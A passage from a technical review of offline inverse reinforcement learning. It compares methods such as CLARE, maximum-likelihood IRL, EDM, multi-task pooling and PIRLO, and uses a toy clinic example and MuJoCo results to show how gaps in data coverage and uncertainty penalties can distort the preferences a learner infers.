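To minimise the bound, the policy should visit demonstrated pairs as often as the demonstrator did, unless the model is too inaccurate there. It should avoid a demonstrated pair if the model error there, multiplied by C, exceeds that of the best-modelled pair by more than 2. If C is 198 and the best-modelled pair has no error, an error of just over 1% is enough to rule a pair out. The policy should make those visits to the best-modelled pairs instead.

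Nobody knows the true model error in practice, so CLARE trains several neural networks that each predict a range of next states, and it uses the widest range as its measure of uncertainty. It treats pairs above a threshold u as uncertain and the rest as certain. The measure can mislead because a treatment whose outcomes naturally vary has a wide predicted range even when clinicians have recorded it many times.

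Suppose there are 5,000 demonstrated pairs and 5,000 from a random policy, and the model is uncertain about 1,000 of each. The weights then remove the 1,000 uncertain demonstrations from the target and spread their share evenly over the 8,000 certain pairs, half of which come from the random policy. Each of those random pairs counts for a ninth as much as a retained demonstration, and together they make up 10% of the target.

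That may be sensible for a robot that should avoid unfamiliar situations, but it distorts estimates of what the demonstrator values. A clinician's response to a rare emergency is assigned too little reward because there are few similar records, while a random choice is assigned too much because the model can predict its result.

### What CLARE achieved in 2023

The tests used four robots (Half-Cheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant) in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with data from D4RL. The main comparison used 10,000 state-action pairs and averaged the results over seven runs. CLARE had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. The other methods included behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function directly and calculates a reward from it. With 10,000 demonstrated pairs, CLARE scored 4,990 on Walker2d, compared with 5,010 for the expert data, 2,445 for IQ-Learn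 and 1,666 for cloning. On Half-Cheetah it scored 4,975, less than half the expert data's 10,749.

A second test shows what the diverse data contributed.

| Robot | 5,000 demonstrated pairs | Plus 5,000 random pairs | Plus 5,000 medium-quality pairs | 10,000 demonstrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 |

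Medium-quality data helped on all three robots. Random data made almost no difference on two of them and lowered the Half-Cheetah score by a third. These scores measure only how well the policy performs, so random data might still have improved the reward, because they include the results of actions the demonstrator avoids.

Yue and colleagues also chose the threshold u using the simulator and its true reward, which a batch learner does not have. They tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for each robot and dataset, and kept the value that scored best in the simulator. On Walker2d with expert and random data, the score was 2,990 at 0.6 and 1,083 at 0.8.

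Finally, they used the learned reward to train a new policy in the real simulator instead of the learned model. The reward worked well, and training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute this to the learned reward's conservatism, which penalises risk. If they are right, the learned reward includes an aversion to risk that the true reward lacks, which helps training but makes the learned reward a less accurate description of the task.

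### A likelihood with a penalty inside it

Offline maximum-likelihood IRL separates the two jobs. Zeng and colleagues fit a transition model once, then solve a problem with two levels:

1. The lower level takes a reward r as given and finds the policy π_r that maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + U(s, a) plus the entropy bonus, inside the learned model.
2. The upper level looks for the reward whose policy π_r makes the demonstrated actions most probable.

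U(s, a) is the uncertainty penalty, a negative number that is further from zero where the model is less certain. One version again uses the widest range that any network in the ensemble predicts.

Solving the lower-level problem for every reward would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between policy and reward updates. In each round, it improves the policy slightly, samples one demonstration and one simulated trajectory, and adjusts the reward to favour the demonstration over the simulated trajectory. For a linear reward, the update direction is the usual difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and those of the candidate policy.

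The 2023 experiments used three robots and three D4RL collections of transitions. The "medium" collection has a million transitions from a half-trained policy, "medium-expert" adds data from an expert-level policy, and "medium-replay" has everything recorded while training a policy. The table shows average scores over six runs with 5,000 demonstrated steps. Cloning and ValueDICE, another imitation method, used only the demonstrations, so their scores don't vary with the collection.

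| Robot | Transition data | Maximum-likelihood IRL | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
| Half-Cheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
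| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 959 | 5,384 |
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |

Maximum-likelihood IRL scored best in six of the nine cases, but not on any of the Hopper datasets. The number of demonstrations had surprisingly little effect. On Half-Cheetah with medium-expert data, the score was 10,812 with 1,000 demonstrated steps and 11,276 with 10,000. Replacing the medium-expert transitions with medium ones lowered the score by over 3,000 points with either number of demonstrated steps. The quality of the transition model seems to have been the main constraint.

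CLARE did much worse here than in its own paper, where it scored 4,889 on Half-Cheetah with equal amounts of expert and medium data. Zeng and colleagues argue that CLARE imitates all the data, so a few demonstrations have little influence among a million mediocre transitions. CLARE's formula only partly supports this, because the diverse data replace a demonstration only if the model is uncertain about that demonstration. Yue and colleagues' own results fit the argument better. With 50,000 medium-quality pairs, CLARE scored 4,754 on Half-Cheetah when it had 2,000 demonstrated pairs and 10,930 when it had 50,000. The lower score is close to the medium data's 4,668. But copying the medium policy would not produce a score of 841, so differences in tuning or implementation probably contributed too.

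Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reward could be reused. They used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then ran an offline learning algorithm on the result. The scores were similar to those from inferring a reward directly on the medium-replay data. This is a fair test of practical use, but both datasets used the same robot and physics, and the new policy again came from a conservative planner.

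Kang, writing in June 2026, describes the method as a neural version of an approach that econometricians have used since the 1990s, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Kang considers the penalty the only substantive addition. It helps limit wild extrapolation, and researchers could add it to almost any other estimator.

### How the reward can cancel the penalty

The lower level uses the reward only in combination with the penalty. Its Q-function satisfies

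Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + U(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b),

where P̂ is the learned transition model. Now replace the penalty U with another penalty, U′, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + U(s, a) − U′(s, a).

Then r′ + U′ equals r + U, so the Q-function, the policy and the likelihood all stay the same. A learner with a flexible enough reward class can therefore cancel any change in the penalty with an opposite change in the reward. If it adds a penalty of 2 to some pair, the fitted reward for that pair goes up by 2.

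When the model is uncertain about an action the demonstrator took, CLARE lowers the reward for that action. Maximum-likelihood IRL raises it instead, because the reward has to explain why the demonstrator took the action despite the penalty for uncertainty.

We can calculate the size of the effect for the clinician who treats 99% of unstable patients (state A) and waits with 99% of stable ones (state B), assuming that unstable patients stay unstable without treatment. Without a penalty, a linear reward with weights of 13.8 on stability and −4.6 on the drug fits perfectly. Now suppose the learner penalises the two rare choices, waiting in A and treating in B, because it has few records of them.

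| Penalty on the two rare choices | Fitted reward, wait in A | Fitted reward, treat in B | Predicted chance of waiting in A once the penalty is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.2 | 7% |
| 5 | 5 | 14.2 | 60% |

Each reward reproduces the clinician's choices exactly, as long as the planner keeps applying the matching penalty. The last column shows the result of dropping the penalty, which someone might do after a new study establishes what happens to untreated patients. Without the penalty, the reward inferred under the largest one predicts that the clinician will leave most unstable patients untreated. Shaping the reward would not correct this, because shaping does not change predictions in the same environment.

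### When a restricted reward prevents the trade

A restricted reward class can make the cancellation impossible. The learner can hide a change from U to U′ only if the class contains two rewards that differ by

U(s, a) − U′(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state. Otherwise, changing the penalty also changes the best achievable fit, and the data carry some information about which penalty is reasonable.

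In the clinic, two features don't restrict the reward enough. With two weights and only two observed probabilities, the weights can change to offset the penalty completely. A penalty of 2 shrinks both weights by 44%. A penalty of 5 makes the weight on stability −1.2 and the weight on the drug 0.4, so a clinician whose behavior hasn't changed seems to dislike stable patients and like giving the drug.

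If the drug's weight were independently known to be −4.6, it could not change to offset the penalty. A penalty of 2 would then imply that the clinician treats 0.14% of stable patients, but the rate in the records is 1%. Offsetting is also harder in larger problems, because a handful of weights cannot cancel a penalty that varies in complicated ways over thousands of states. Even then, a wrong penalty biases the weights, because fitting moves them towards whatever compromise best matches the data. Both 2023 methods used neural networks for the reward, which restrict it much less than a handful of weights would.

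The penalty also resembles a preference if the transition data come mainly from the demonstrator, because the pairs with few records are then the ones the demonstrator avoids. In the version of the clinic where untreated patients recover anyway, no linear reward explains the clinician's choices. A penalty of 4.6 on the two rare choices explains them perfectly, with a drug weight of zero. The learner would conclude that the clinician is indifferent to the drug, even though the fit comes entirely from the penalty.

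### Is it enough to cover what the demonstrator visits?

Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition data need not cover everything. If there are enough records of each pair that the demonstrator visits, then with high probability

L(r*) − L(r̂) ≤ ε,

where L is the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, r̂ is the fitted reward and r* is the best reward in the class. The required number of transitions grows with the number of pairs the demonstrator visits, multiplied by the number of states the demonstrator visits, and with 1/ε². For linear rewards, they also prove that any point where the algorithm settles meets this guarantee.

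This is consistent with Lazzati and colleagues' negative result for demonstration-only data because the two results concern different quantities. Zeng and colleagues bound the loss in likelihood, and every reward that implies the same policy has the same likelihood. For example, suppose the reward class contains log π(a | s) − U(s, a), where π is the demonstrator's policy and U is the penalty. Adding the penalty gives log π(a | s), which only restates the policy and fits perfectly under any transition model. The guarantee then holds with ε = 0 whether or not untreated patients recover. Zeng and colleagues' theorems bound the likelihood gap and the algorithm's convergence, although Kang credits them with a bound on the squared error of the reward itself.

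The two results also assume different demonstrators. Lazzati and colleagues assume one who always takes the same action in a given state. As Kang points out, maximum-likelihood IRL assumes a softmax demonstrator, who takes every action with some probability. "Every pair the demonstrator visits" then means every action in every visited state, and covering all of these can take a lot of data. In the clinic, waiting in A makes up about 0.5% of the discounted visits, so the learner would need about 200,000 transitions from the clinician's own records to get 1,000 examples of it.

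Rare actions also have little effect on the average model error over the demonstrator's visits, which is the quantity used in the proof. If a model predicts that untreated patients always recover when in fact they never do, that average rises by only 0.01. But if waiting is assumed to earn 0, the same mistake halves the inferred reward for treating an unstable patient, from 9.2 to 4.6.

### The case for skipping the reward

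Much of this difficulty is avoidable if the aim is only to imitate. Energy-based distribution matching (EDM), a strictly batch imitation learning method from Jarrett and colleagues (2020), trains a policy from demonstrations without a transition model, a simulator or any estimates for candidate policies. It uses one network that gives each action in a state a score, f(s, a). The softmax of the scores is the policy, and the log of their summed exponentials, log Σ exp f(s, a), measures how common the state should be. Training makes the recorded actions likely and the recorded states common under the model, so EDM uses information from the states that behavioural cloning ignores.

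The two parts are only loosely linked, because adding a number c(s) to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged but makes that state more common by c(s) on the log scale. A flexible network can therefore fit the recorded states without learning which states its policy would lead to. The same free number per state makes rewards ambiguous in the softmax model, so the scores cannot serve as preferences either.

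The evidence on performance is mixed. In Yue and colleagues' 2023 tests, EDM scored 190 on Walker2d with 10,000 demonstrated pairs, while behavioral cloning scored 1,666. The gap may partly reflect the task, since a softmax suits a short list of actions better than a robot's continuous movements.

Islam assesses EDM more favourably in a 2026 dissertation on offline apprenticeship learning and bases most of the new methods on it. Islam's main criticism is that EDM assumes all demonstrators share one fixed reward. The version that groups demonstrations by reward predicted students' decisions better than the other apprenticeship methods in the comparison. EDM also produced the more successful policy in the live classroom trial. The other policy, trained with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that optimises a given reward, overrode students more than twice as often.

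Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that learning a reward or value function can make imitation easier, since it can ignore choices that don't affect the outcome, but that this advantage depends on interaction with the expert. Their algorithm asks the expert what to do in states that the learner reaches, and it succeeds whenever the learner can represent the expert's value function. They prove that this condition is not enough when the dataset is fixed. Under this condition alone, every offline method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, and one important group of value-based methods can fall short of the expert even with unlimited data.

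These results favour direct imitation for a hospital that wants a program to act like its clinicians under present conditions. However, a copied policy doesn't show what the clinicians are trying to achieve, and it can't adapt to a new drug.

### Borrowing coverage from other demonstrators

Data from demonstrators with different goals can fill some of the gaps in coverage without a penalty. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward for each of many demonstrators in the same environment, each of whom may visit only part of it.

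The method relies on a low-rank assumption. For each demonstrator, it lists the log-odds of choosing each action over a fixed reference action in every state, and it assumes that each list is a weighted combination of a few shared patterns. In the simplest case, with one pattern, the lists are proportional. Suppose one clinician's log-odds of treating are 2 on an ordinary ward and 4 in intensive care. A colleague whose log-odds are 1 on the ward should then have log-odds of 2 in intensive care, an 88% chance of treating, even if the colleague has never worked there.

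Tran and colleagues first estimate the patterns and each demonstrator's weights together. They then apply GenPQR's reward calculation to each pattern and combine the results. With 128 demonstrators and a handful of patterns, they run this slow calculation only a handful of times, and the method was up to 13 times faster than applying GenPQR to each demonstrator separately. The approximation adds some error, which had little or no effect on reward recovery in their tests.

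The experiments used three simulated environments with known rewards: navigation through four rooms, motorway driving and a recommender system whose users tire of repeated topics. The main measure was the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a demonstrator had never visited but other demonstrators had. The table gives the results for 128 demonstrators with 500 decisions each.

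| Environment | Shared patterns | Separate GenPQR | Four groups with one reward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Unlike most of the 2023 evidence, these figures compare the inferred rewards directly with the true rewards. More data from the same demonstrator was a partial substitute. With 10,000 decisions from each demonstrator, separate estimates nearly caught up in the driving task, where demonstrators eventually saw most situations, but not in the other two tasks. A further experiment, in which the researchers deleted selected records, links the gain to coverage rather than the amount of data.

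The rewards also transferred better. Tran and colleagues changed the recommender to offer less of each user's favourite genre, which pushed users towards content they had rarely chosen. For every additional 10% of time a policy spent in states outside a user's own data, the normalised return fell by about 17 points with IQ-Learn and 18 with separate GenPQR. The return showed no clear decline with shared patterns.

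Pooling works only if the demonstrators who visit a state differ in enough ways to show every shared pattern there. If only cautious clinicians work in intensive care, researchers can't learn from their records how a less cautious colleague would respond. Pooling also provides no data on the results of an action that no clinician ever takes. The low-rank assumption is an approximation that doesn't follow even from linear preferences, though researchers can test it on observed choices.

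Pooling data across demonstrators also does not remove the ambiguity between equivalent rewards, because each new demonstrator adds another unknown reward. Tran and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that one known normalisation holds for every demonstrator, and they score the learned rewards against true rewards that satisfy it. They also assume that all demonstrators face the same transition probabilities, which may not hold across hospitals with different patients or nursing care. The method has not yet been tested on real behavioural data.

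## How can a preference be told from an artefact of the data?

### Why held-out decisions are not enough

The usual check on a learned reward is action matching on held-out decisions, which compares only the most likely action and ignores the predicted probabilities. Suppose a clinician treats 99% of unstable patients. A reward that predicts treatment 99% of the time and one that predicts it 51% of the time both make treatment the first choice, so both match 99% of the held-out decisions about those patients. Scoring the predicted probabilities would separate these two rewards, but the log-policy reward, which only restates how often the clinician chooses each action, would still get the best possible score.

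Held-out decisions also come from the same demonstrators in the same situations as the training data. A state-action pair missing from one set is probably missing from the other too, so an error there lowers neither score. Such errors were large in the simulated driving task of Tran and colleagues, who fitted GenPQR separately to each of eight drivers, using 100 decisions per driver. In states that only other drivers had visited, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was −0.11, so the learned rewards tended to be slightly higher where the true rewards were lower.

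Several other tests can detect errors of this kind, though each of them misses something.

### Testing a reward in every plausible world

PIRLO, the pessimistic algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues, can test any proposed reward, including one that a different algorithm has learned. It uses the demonstrator's records and a second dataset that may show the results of other actions. From these it builds a confidence set, which contains every transition model that is compatible with the data:

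- For a recorded state-action pair, the next-state probabilities must lie within a margin of the recorded frequencies. The margin shrinks as records accumulate.
- The demonstrator's own action cannot lead to a state that the demonstrator never reached at the following step.
- For a pair without records, any next state is possible.

PIRLO then works backwards from the last step and calculates an upper and a lower Q-value for each state and action. The upper value, Q⁺, is the expected return if the transitions are as favourable as the confidence set allows, and the lower value, Q⁻, is the expected return if they are as unfavourable as it allows. Both calculations use the demonstrator's actions in states the demonstrator visited and the best action elsewhere.

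The test compares the demonstrator's action e with each alternative b in the visited states. If Q⁺(e) is below Q⁻(b) for any alternative, the reward is infeasible, because e is worse than b even under the assumptions most favourable to e. If Q⁻(e) is at least Q⁺(b) for every alternative, the reward is feasible. Otherwise, the data are insufficient and the reward is undecided. Findings of feasible or infeasible are correct with high probability, provided the demonstrator is optimal.

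Under the true reward in the original clinic, which has many records of treated patients, both Q-values for treating in state A are close to 1. Waiting once and then returning to the clinician's policy is worth 0.5 if the patient stays unstable and 2 if the patient recovers. Since 1 lies between 0.5 and 2, the true reward is undecided. If extra records showed that at most 30% of untreated patients recover in one step, Q⁺ for waiting would fall to 0.95 and the reward would become feasible.

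The two bounds may rely on different transition models, so PIRLO can compare the demonstrator's action under one model with the alternative under another. An exact test would use the same model for both, but this leads to a type of optimisation problem that is hard to solve in general. Allowing different models can leave PIRLO undecided about a reward that the exact test would settle, but it can't make an infeasible reward look feasible.

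### Ten drivers and three rewards

Lazzati and colleagues illustrated the test with recordings of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each trajectory had 400 steps, and at each step the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward. The recordings described the traffic with 25 features. To make the number of states manageable, the researchers kept only whether the left, right and forward directions were free, whether the car was changing lanes, and which of five speed ranges it was in, giving 80 states. They estimated the transitions from all ten drivers together and tested three rewards against each driver separately.

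| Reward | Feasible | Undecided | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying: positive for the driver's own actions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-designed: negative for a blocked right lane, a car ahead or a lane change | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Hand-designed reward with the sign reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The test rejected the reversed reward for every driver, so it can detect a badly wrong reward. However, it certified only the reward that restates the driver's behaviour.

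The four rejections of the hand-designed reward are also hard to interpret. Each of the 80 states can include situations that looked different to a driver, and Lazzati and colleagues note that this made the drivers' choices look more random. PIRLO, however, assumes that a driver always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The researchers also removed some transitions that violated the test's assumptions. If they had kept them, even the copying reward would not have been certified. The rejections could therefore reflect the coarse description of traffic rather than what those four drivers wanted.

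Anyone who runs the test on a learned reward could also run it on the copying reward and the reversed reward. If the copying reward is feasible and the learned reward is undecided, the data don't support preferring the learned reward.

### Deleting records on purpose

Another way to find out whether a reward depends on thin coverage is to make the coverage thinner and refit. Tran and colleagues did this for their method of pooling demonstrators, which describes each demonstrator's log-odds as a weighted combination of shared patterns. For a given state s, let uᵢ be the vector of demonstrator i's weights, and let dᵢ(s) be the share of all the data that comes from demonstrator i in that state. The matrix

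G(s) = Σ dᵢ(s) uᵢ uᵢᵀ, with the sum running over demonstrators i,

describes what their records can reveal there. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues λⱼ(s) measure how well the records cover each direction. The state contributes

Σ λⱼ(s) × (error along direction j)², with the sum running over directions j,

to the data-weighted error. If an eigenvalue is zero, an error along that direction adds nothing to the training loss, however large it is. The same holds for held-out decisions by the same demonstrators, because their records cover the same directions.

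Suppose there are two patterns, and intensive care clinicians have weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2). We can learn only the sum of the two patterns' values from their records. If the fitted value is 1 too high for the first pattern and 1 too low for the second, the model still predicts all their choices correctly. But for a ward clinician with weights (1, 0), the predicted log-odds in intensive care are off by 1.

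Tran and colleagues selected some states and found the best-covered direction in each. They deleted more and more observations from the demonstrators who contributed most to that direction. They deleted the same number from matched control states, but without regard to direction, and none from placebo states. After refitting, the error along the targeted direction grew steadily with the amount deleted. The extra error relative to the control states was concentrated in that direction, so it came from losing particular information and not simply from having less data.

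They could measure the error because they knew the true log-odds. With real data, an analyst can only observe how much the learned reward changes. If it changes a lot when a few demonstrators are removed, but hardly at all in the controls, the conclusion depends on those few people.

The deletions should remove whole demonstrators or whole visits, not selected actions. Suppose 500 decisions about unstable patients include five waits, and that untreated patients stay unstable. If waiting earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.5, the inferred reward for treating an unstable patient is 9.2. Deleting four of the five waits raises it to 12.4, because the clinician now appears to wait only 0.2% of the time. This deletion changes the apparent behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about coverage.

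A deletion test can also fail to expose an artefact that comes from missing data, because it only removes existing records. In the original clinic, where nobody waits with an unstable patient, the inferred value of a stable day depends on an assumed recovery rate. Removing half of the treated patients would leave that value unchanged, so the test would make the reward look more reliable than it is.

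### Refitting under different assumptions

Refitting means fitting the reward again to the same data with different modelling choices. For the clinician who treats 99% of unstable patients and waits with 99% of stable ones, an analyst might assume a linear reward with one weight for stability and one for the drug. Among 500 decisions about unstable patients, about five would be waits. Even if none of those five patients recovered, the analyst couldn't confidently rule out a 40% chance of recovery without treatment, which would produce this result 8% of the time. The analyst can't determine the discount factor from the records either.

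If the recovery probability is p and the discount factor is γ, the inferred worth of a stable day is 2/(γ(1 − p)) − 1 doses. The table shows four combinations of p and γ, all of which fit the clinician's choices perfectly.

| Assumed recovery probability | Assumed discount factor | Weight on stability | Weight on the drug | Doses per stable day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 13.8 | −4.6 | 3.0 |
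| 0 | 0.9 | 5.6 | −4.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 26.0 | −4.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 12.4 | −4.6 | 2.7 |

The clinician's dislike of giving the drug appears in all four fits, but the estimated worth of a stable day ranges from 1.2 to 5.7 doses, and an honest report would give that range. The choice of refits also matters. The first and last rows differ in both assumptions but nearly agree, because the two changes offset each other. An analyst who compared only those two might conclude that a stable day is worth about three doses.

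Even the dislike of the drug can disappear if the analyst assumes that waiting earns 0 or applies a large penalty for uncertainty. To support the claim, the analyst therefore needs reasons from outside the data for using the linear form and rejecting the penalty. A conclusion about how policies rank under present conditions is safer, because changing the normalisation does not alter the ranking.

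Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimators all use the same records. IQ-Learn and GenPQR calculate rewards quite differently, yet in the driving task with 100 decisions per driver, both methods' estimates had a correlation of −0.11 with the true rewards in unvisited states. Pooling the drivers' records gave a correlation of 0.88 on the same task.

The best modelling choice can also depend on the amount of data. Tran and colleagues tested a method that sorts demonstrators into groups and learns one reward per group. In a version of the driving task with five drivers and 100 decisions each, the correlation was 0.23 with two groups and −0.17 with five. With 10,000 decisions each, it was 0.54 with two groups and 0.77 with five.

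No refit can correct for something the records omit, such as a family's wish to limit treatment.

### Simulated demonstrators, with and without a reward

The analyst can test the analysis on simulated data, where they know the true reward because they chose it. They simulate a demonstrator who follows that reward, reduce the simulated data to the size and coverage of the real dataset, and run the whole analysis again. Since nobody knows the transitions for the state-action pairs missing from the real dataset, the analyst has to repeat the test under several assumptions about them.

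In the clinic example, the LSTD estimator that gives each state-action pair its own parameters returned weights of (1, 0) when the true weights were (2, −1). An analyst could not detect this error from the real records, but would see it immediately in a simulation where they had set the weights to (2, −1) themselves.

The simulated dataset has to be as small as the real one. In the driving task with eight drivers, the correlation between GenPQR's inferred rewards and the true rewards in unvisited states rose from −0.11 to 0.79 when the number of decisions per driver increased from 100 to 500. A successful test with 500 decisions per driver would have misled someone with only 100. Scoring visited and unvisited states separately, as Tran and colleagues did, also prevents good results in visited states from hiding bad results in unvisited ones. However, other demonstrators had visited the states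 they counted as unvisited, so the scores don't apply to states that nobody reached.

A second kind of simulation uses demonstrators who have no reward and follow a fixed rule, such as "treat if blood pressure is below 65", with occasional random departures. If the analysis attributes clear and plausible preferences to them, similar results from the real data are poor evidence of preferences.

In the two-state clinic, this test would show that a good fit is not evidence of a preference. If untreated patients stay unstable, a linear reward can fit any combination of treatment rates. A rule-follower who treats 99% of unstable patients and 1% of stable ones gets weights of 13.8 and −4.6, the same as a clinician who holds those preferences. A good fit is stronger evidence in larger problems. With ten states and two actions, a reward with two weights has to match ten treatment rates, so most arbitrary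 rules should fit badly. An analyst could simulate a few hundred such rules and see how many fit as well as the real demonstrators do.

The rules that people follow in practice are rarely arbitrary, though. A committee that valued stable patients and worried about side effects may have written the hospital's protocol. A reward that fits the clinicians' decisions well may then describe the committee's priorities, and the clinicians may just be following the protocol. Simulations with a known reward have a similar weakness, because the simulated demonstrator follows the model of behaviour that the analyst assumed. Passing a simulated test shows that the method works if that model is right.

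### Predicting behaviour after a change

Another test is whether the reward predicts behaviour under new conditions. The analyst fits a reward to records from before the conditions changed, uses it to plan under the new transition probabilities, and compares the resulting plan with what the demonstrator does after the change. In a hospital, the change might be a new drug or better nursing care.

For softmax demonstrators, Tran and colleagues prove an exact link between wrong predictions and lost value:

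loss in return = Σ d(s) KL(s) / (1 − γ), with the sum running over states s.

The return includes the bonus for randomising, and d(s) is the predicted policy's discounted share of visits to state s. KL(s) measures how much the predicted choice probabilities in that state differ from the correct ones, using the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the example where better nursing lets every untreated patient recover, the linear reward predicts that the clinician will treat 1% of unstable patients, and the log-policy reward predicts 99%. If the linear reward is correct, the divergence in state A is 4.5. State A accounts for half of the discounted visits, and 1 − γ is also one half, so the loss is 4.5, or about the penalty for one dose.

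The change has to push behaviour into situations that the old data cover poorly, or the test will be too easy. Tran and colleagues ran the test only in their recommender, because ordinary trajectories in the driving and navigation tasks already included the features that mattered. The recommender was also small enough to solve exactly, so planning errors could not be mistaken for reward errors. Behavioural cloning was competitive with the reward-based methods under the original conditions, but it got worse as the conditions changed more.

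Outside a simulation, a failed prediction can have other causes. The clinicians' priorities may have changed along with the nursing care. The clinicians may also keep treating patients until they notice that patients now recover without treatment. Until then, the copying reward would predict their decisions best, even though it doesn't describe what they want.

### Choosing the conditions in which to observe

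Waiting for the environment to change is slow, and the change may not be informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead let the learner pick one of several available sets of transition probabilities in each round. The learner then sees the demonstrator act under them and updates its estimate of a linear reward.

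The learner measures how informative each set of transitions is by calculating how much the softmax policy would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the policy wouldn't change at all, no number of demonstrations under those transitions can reveal that part of the reward. This is true of shaping and of the rewards of unreachable states. After a warm-up in which it takes each set in turn, the learner picks the one that offers the most information about parts of the reward it still knows little about.

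In the clinic, better nursing would be informative, because the clinician's log-odds of choosing one action over the other for unstable patients would then equal the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss over the available conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many sets of transitions there are to choose from. Under conditions outside the available sets, a further error can remain because the available conditions don't reveal some parts of the reward. More demonstrations can't remove this error.

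The method was tested on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of transitions. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new sets of transitions after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, the training conditions all differed to a similar degree. In the second, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Uniformly different conditions | Unevenly different conditions |
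|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each set of conditions in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Policy copied under one set of conditions | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned under one set of conditions | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The last two rows matter most for batch data. A reward learned under a single set of conditions did worse under new conditions than a copied policy, even though transfer is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward. Varying the conditions mattered much more than choosing them cleverly, at least when they were uniformly different.

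In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable cells is worth more than another.

This method requires new demonstrations, so it can't be applied to a fixed dataset, but a batch analyst could use part of it. The reward directions that can be identified from a set of transitions don't depend on the true reward. With transition models for both the old and the new conditions, an analyst could therefore check in advance whether predictions for the new conditions depend on reward directions that can't be identified under the old ones. This check needs reliable transition models, and the theory also assumes known features and a demonstrator with a known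 level of randomness.

### Deciding with the whole set of rewards

If many rewards pass the tests, choosing one of them may be unnecessary. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the decision the reward will be used to make. For each option, they find the largest loss it could cause under any reward in the feasible set, and they choose the option whose largest loss is smallest.

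The calculation is simple when the analyst wants to estimate how much better one policy is than another. The analyst finds the largest difference in return, M, and the smallest, m, over all feasible rewards. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

In one example, a fictional person, Alice, travels along a three-lane road and places values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on three kinds of object. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how strongly Alice prefers keeping right to keeping left from one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true difference is 0.39, but the feasible rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02. An estimate at the midpoint, 0.20, could be off by at most 0.82, while one based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the interval includes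 zero, the learner can't tell from these six pieces of evidence which policy Alice prefers, and a single learned reward would have hidden that uncertainty.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between treatments. In the original clinic, suppose that untreated patients stay unstable, a stable step is worth 1 and each dose reduces the reward by k. The clinician's behaviour is consistent with any k from 0 to 1. Suppose the hospital then has to switch to a weaker drug that works only 40% of the time at each step. Treating until the patient recovers is worth (0.4 − k)/0.7, while never treating is worth 0. Treating could be worse by up to 0.86, if k is 1, and not treating by up to 0.57, if k is 0. If the hospital has to pick one of these two rules, the cautious choice is not to treat, which is also correct under the true reward, where k is 0.5. A learner that happened to pick a reward with k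 = 0.1 would have recommended treatment.

The approach guards against the worst case and ignores how plausible each reward is, so an absurd reward that nobody has ruled out can determine the decision. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that when the output has to be a reward, the best compromise may lie outside the feasible set and so not explain the demonstrations. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, is not fully offline, because it needs to explore the demonstrator's environment freely to decide which rewards fit a demonstration. With a fixed dataset, the analyst would also have to consider every transition model that the records allow, which would widen the intervals.

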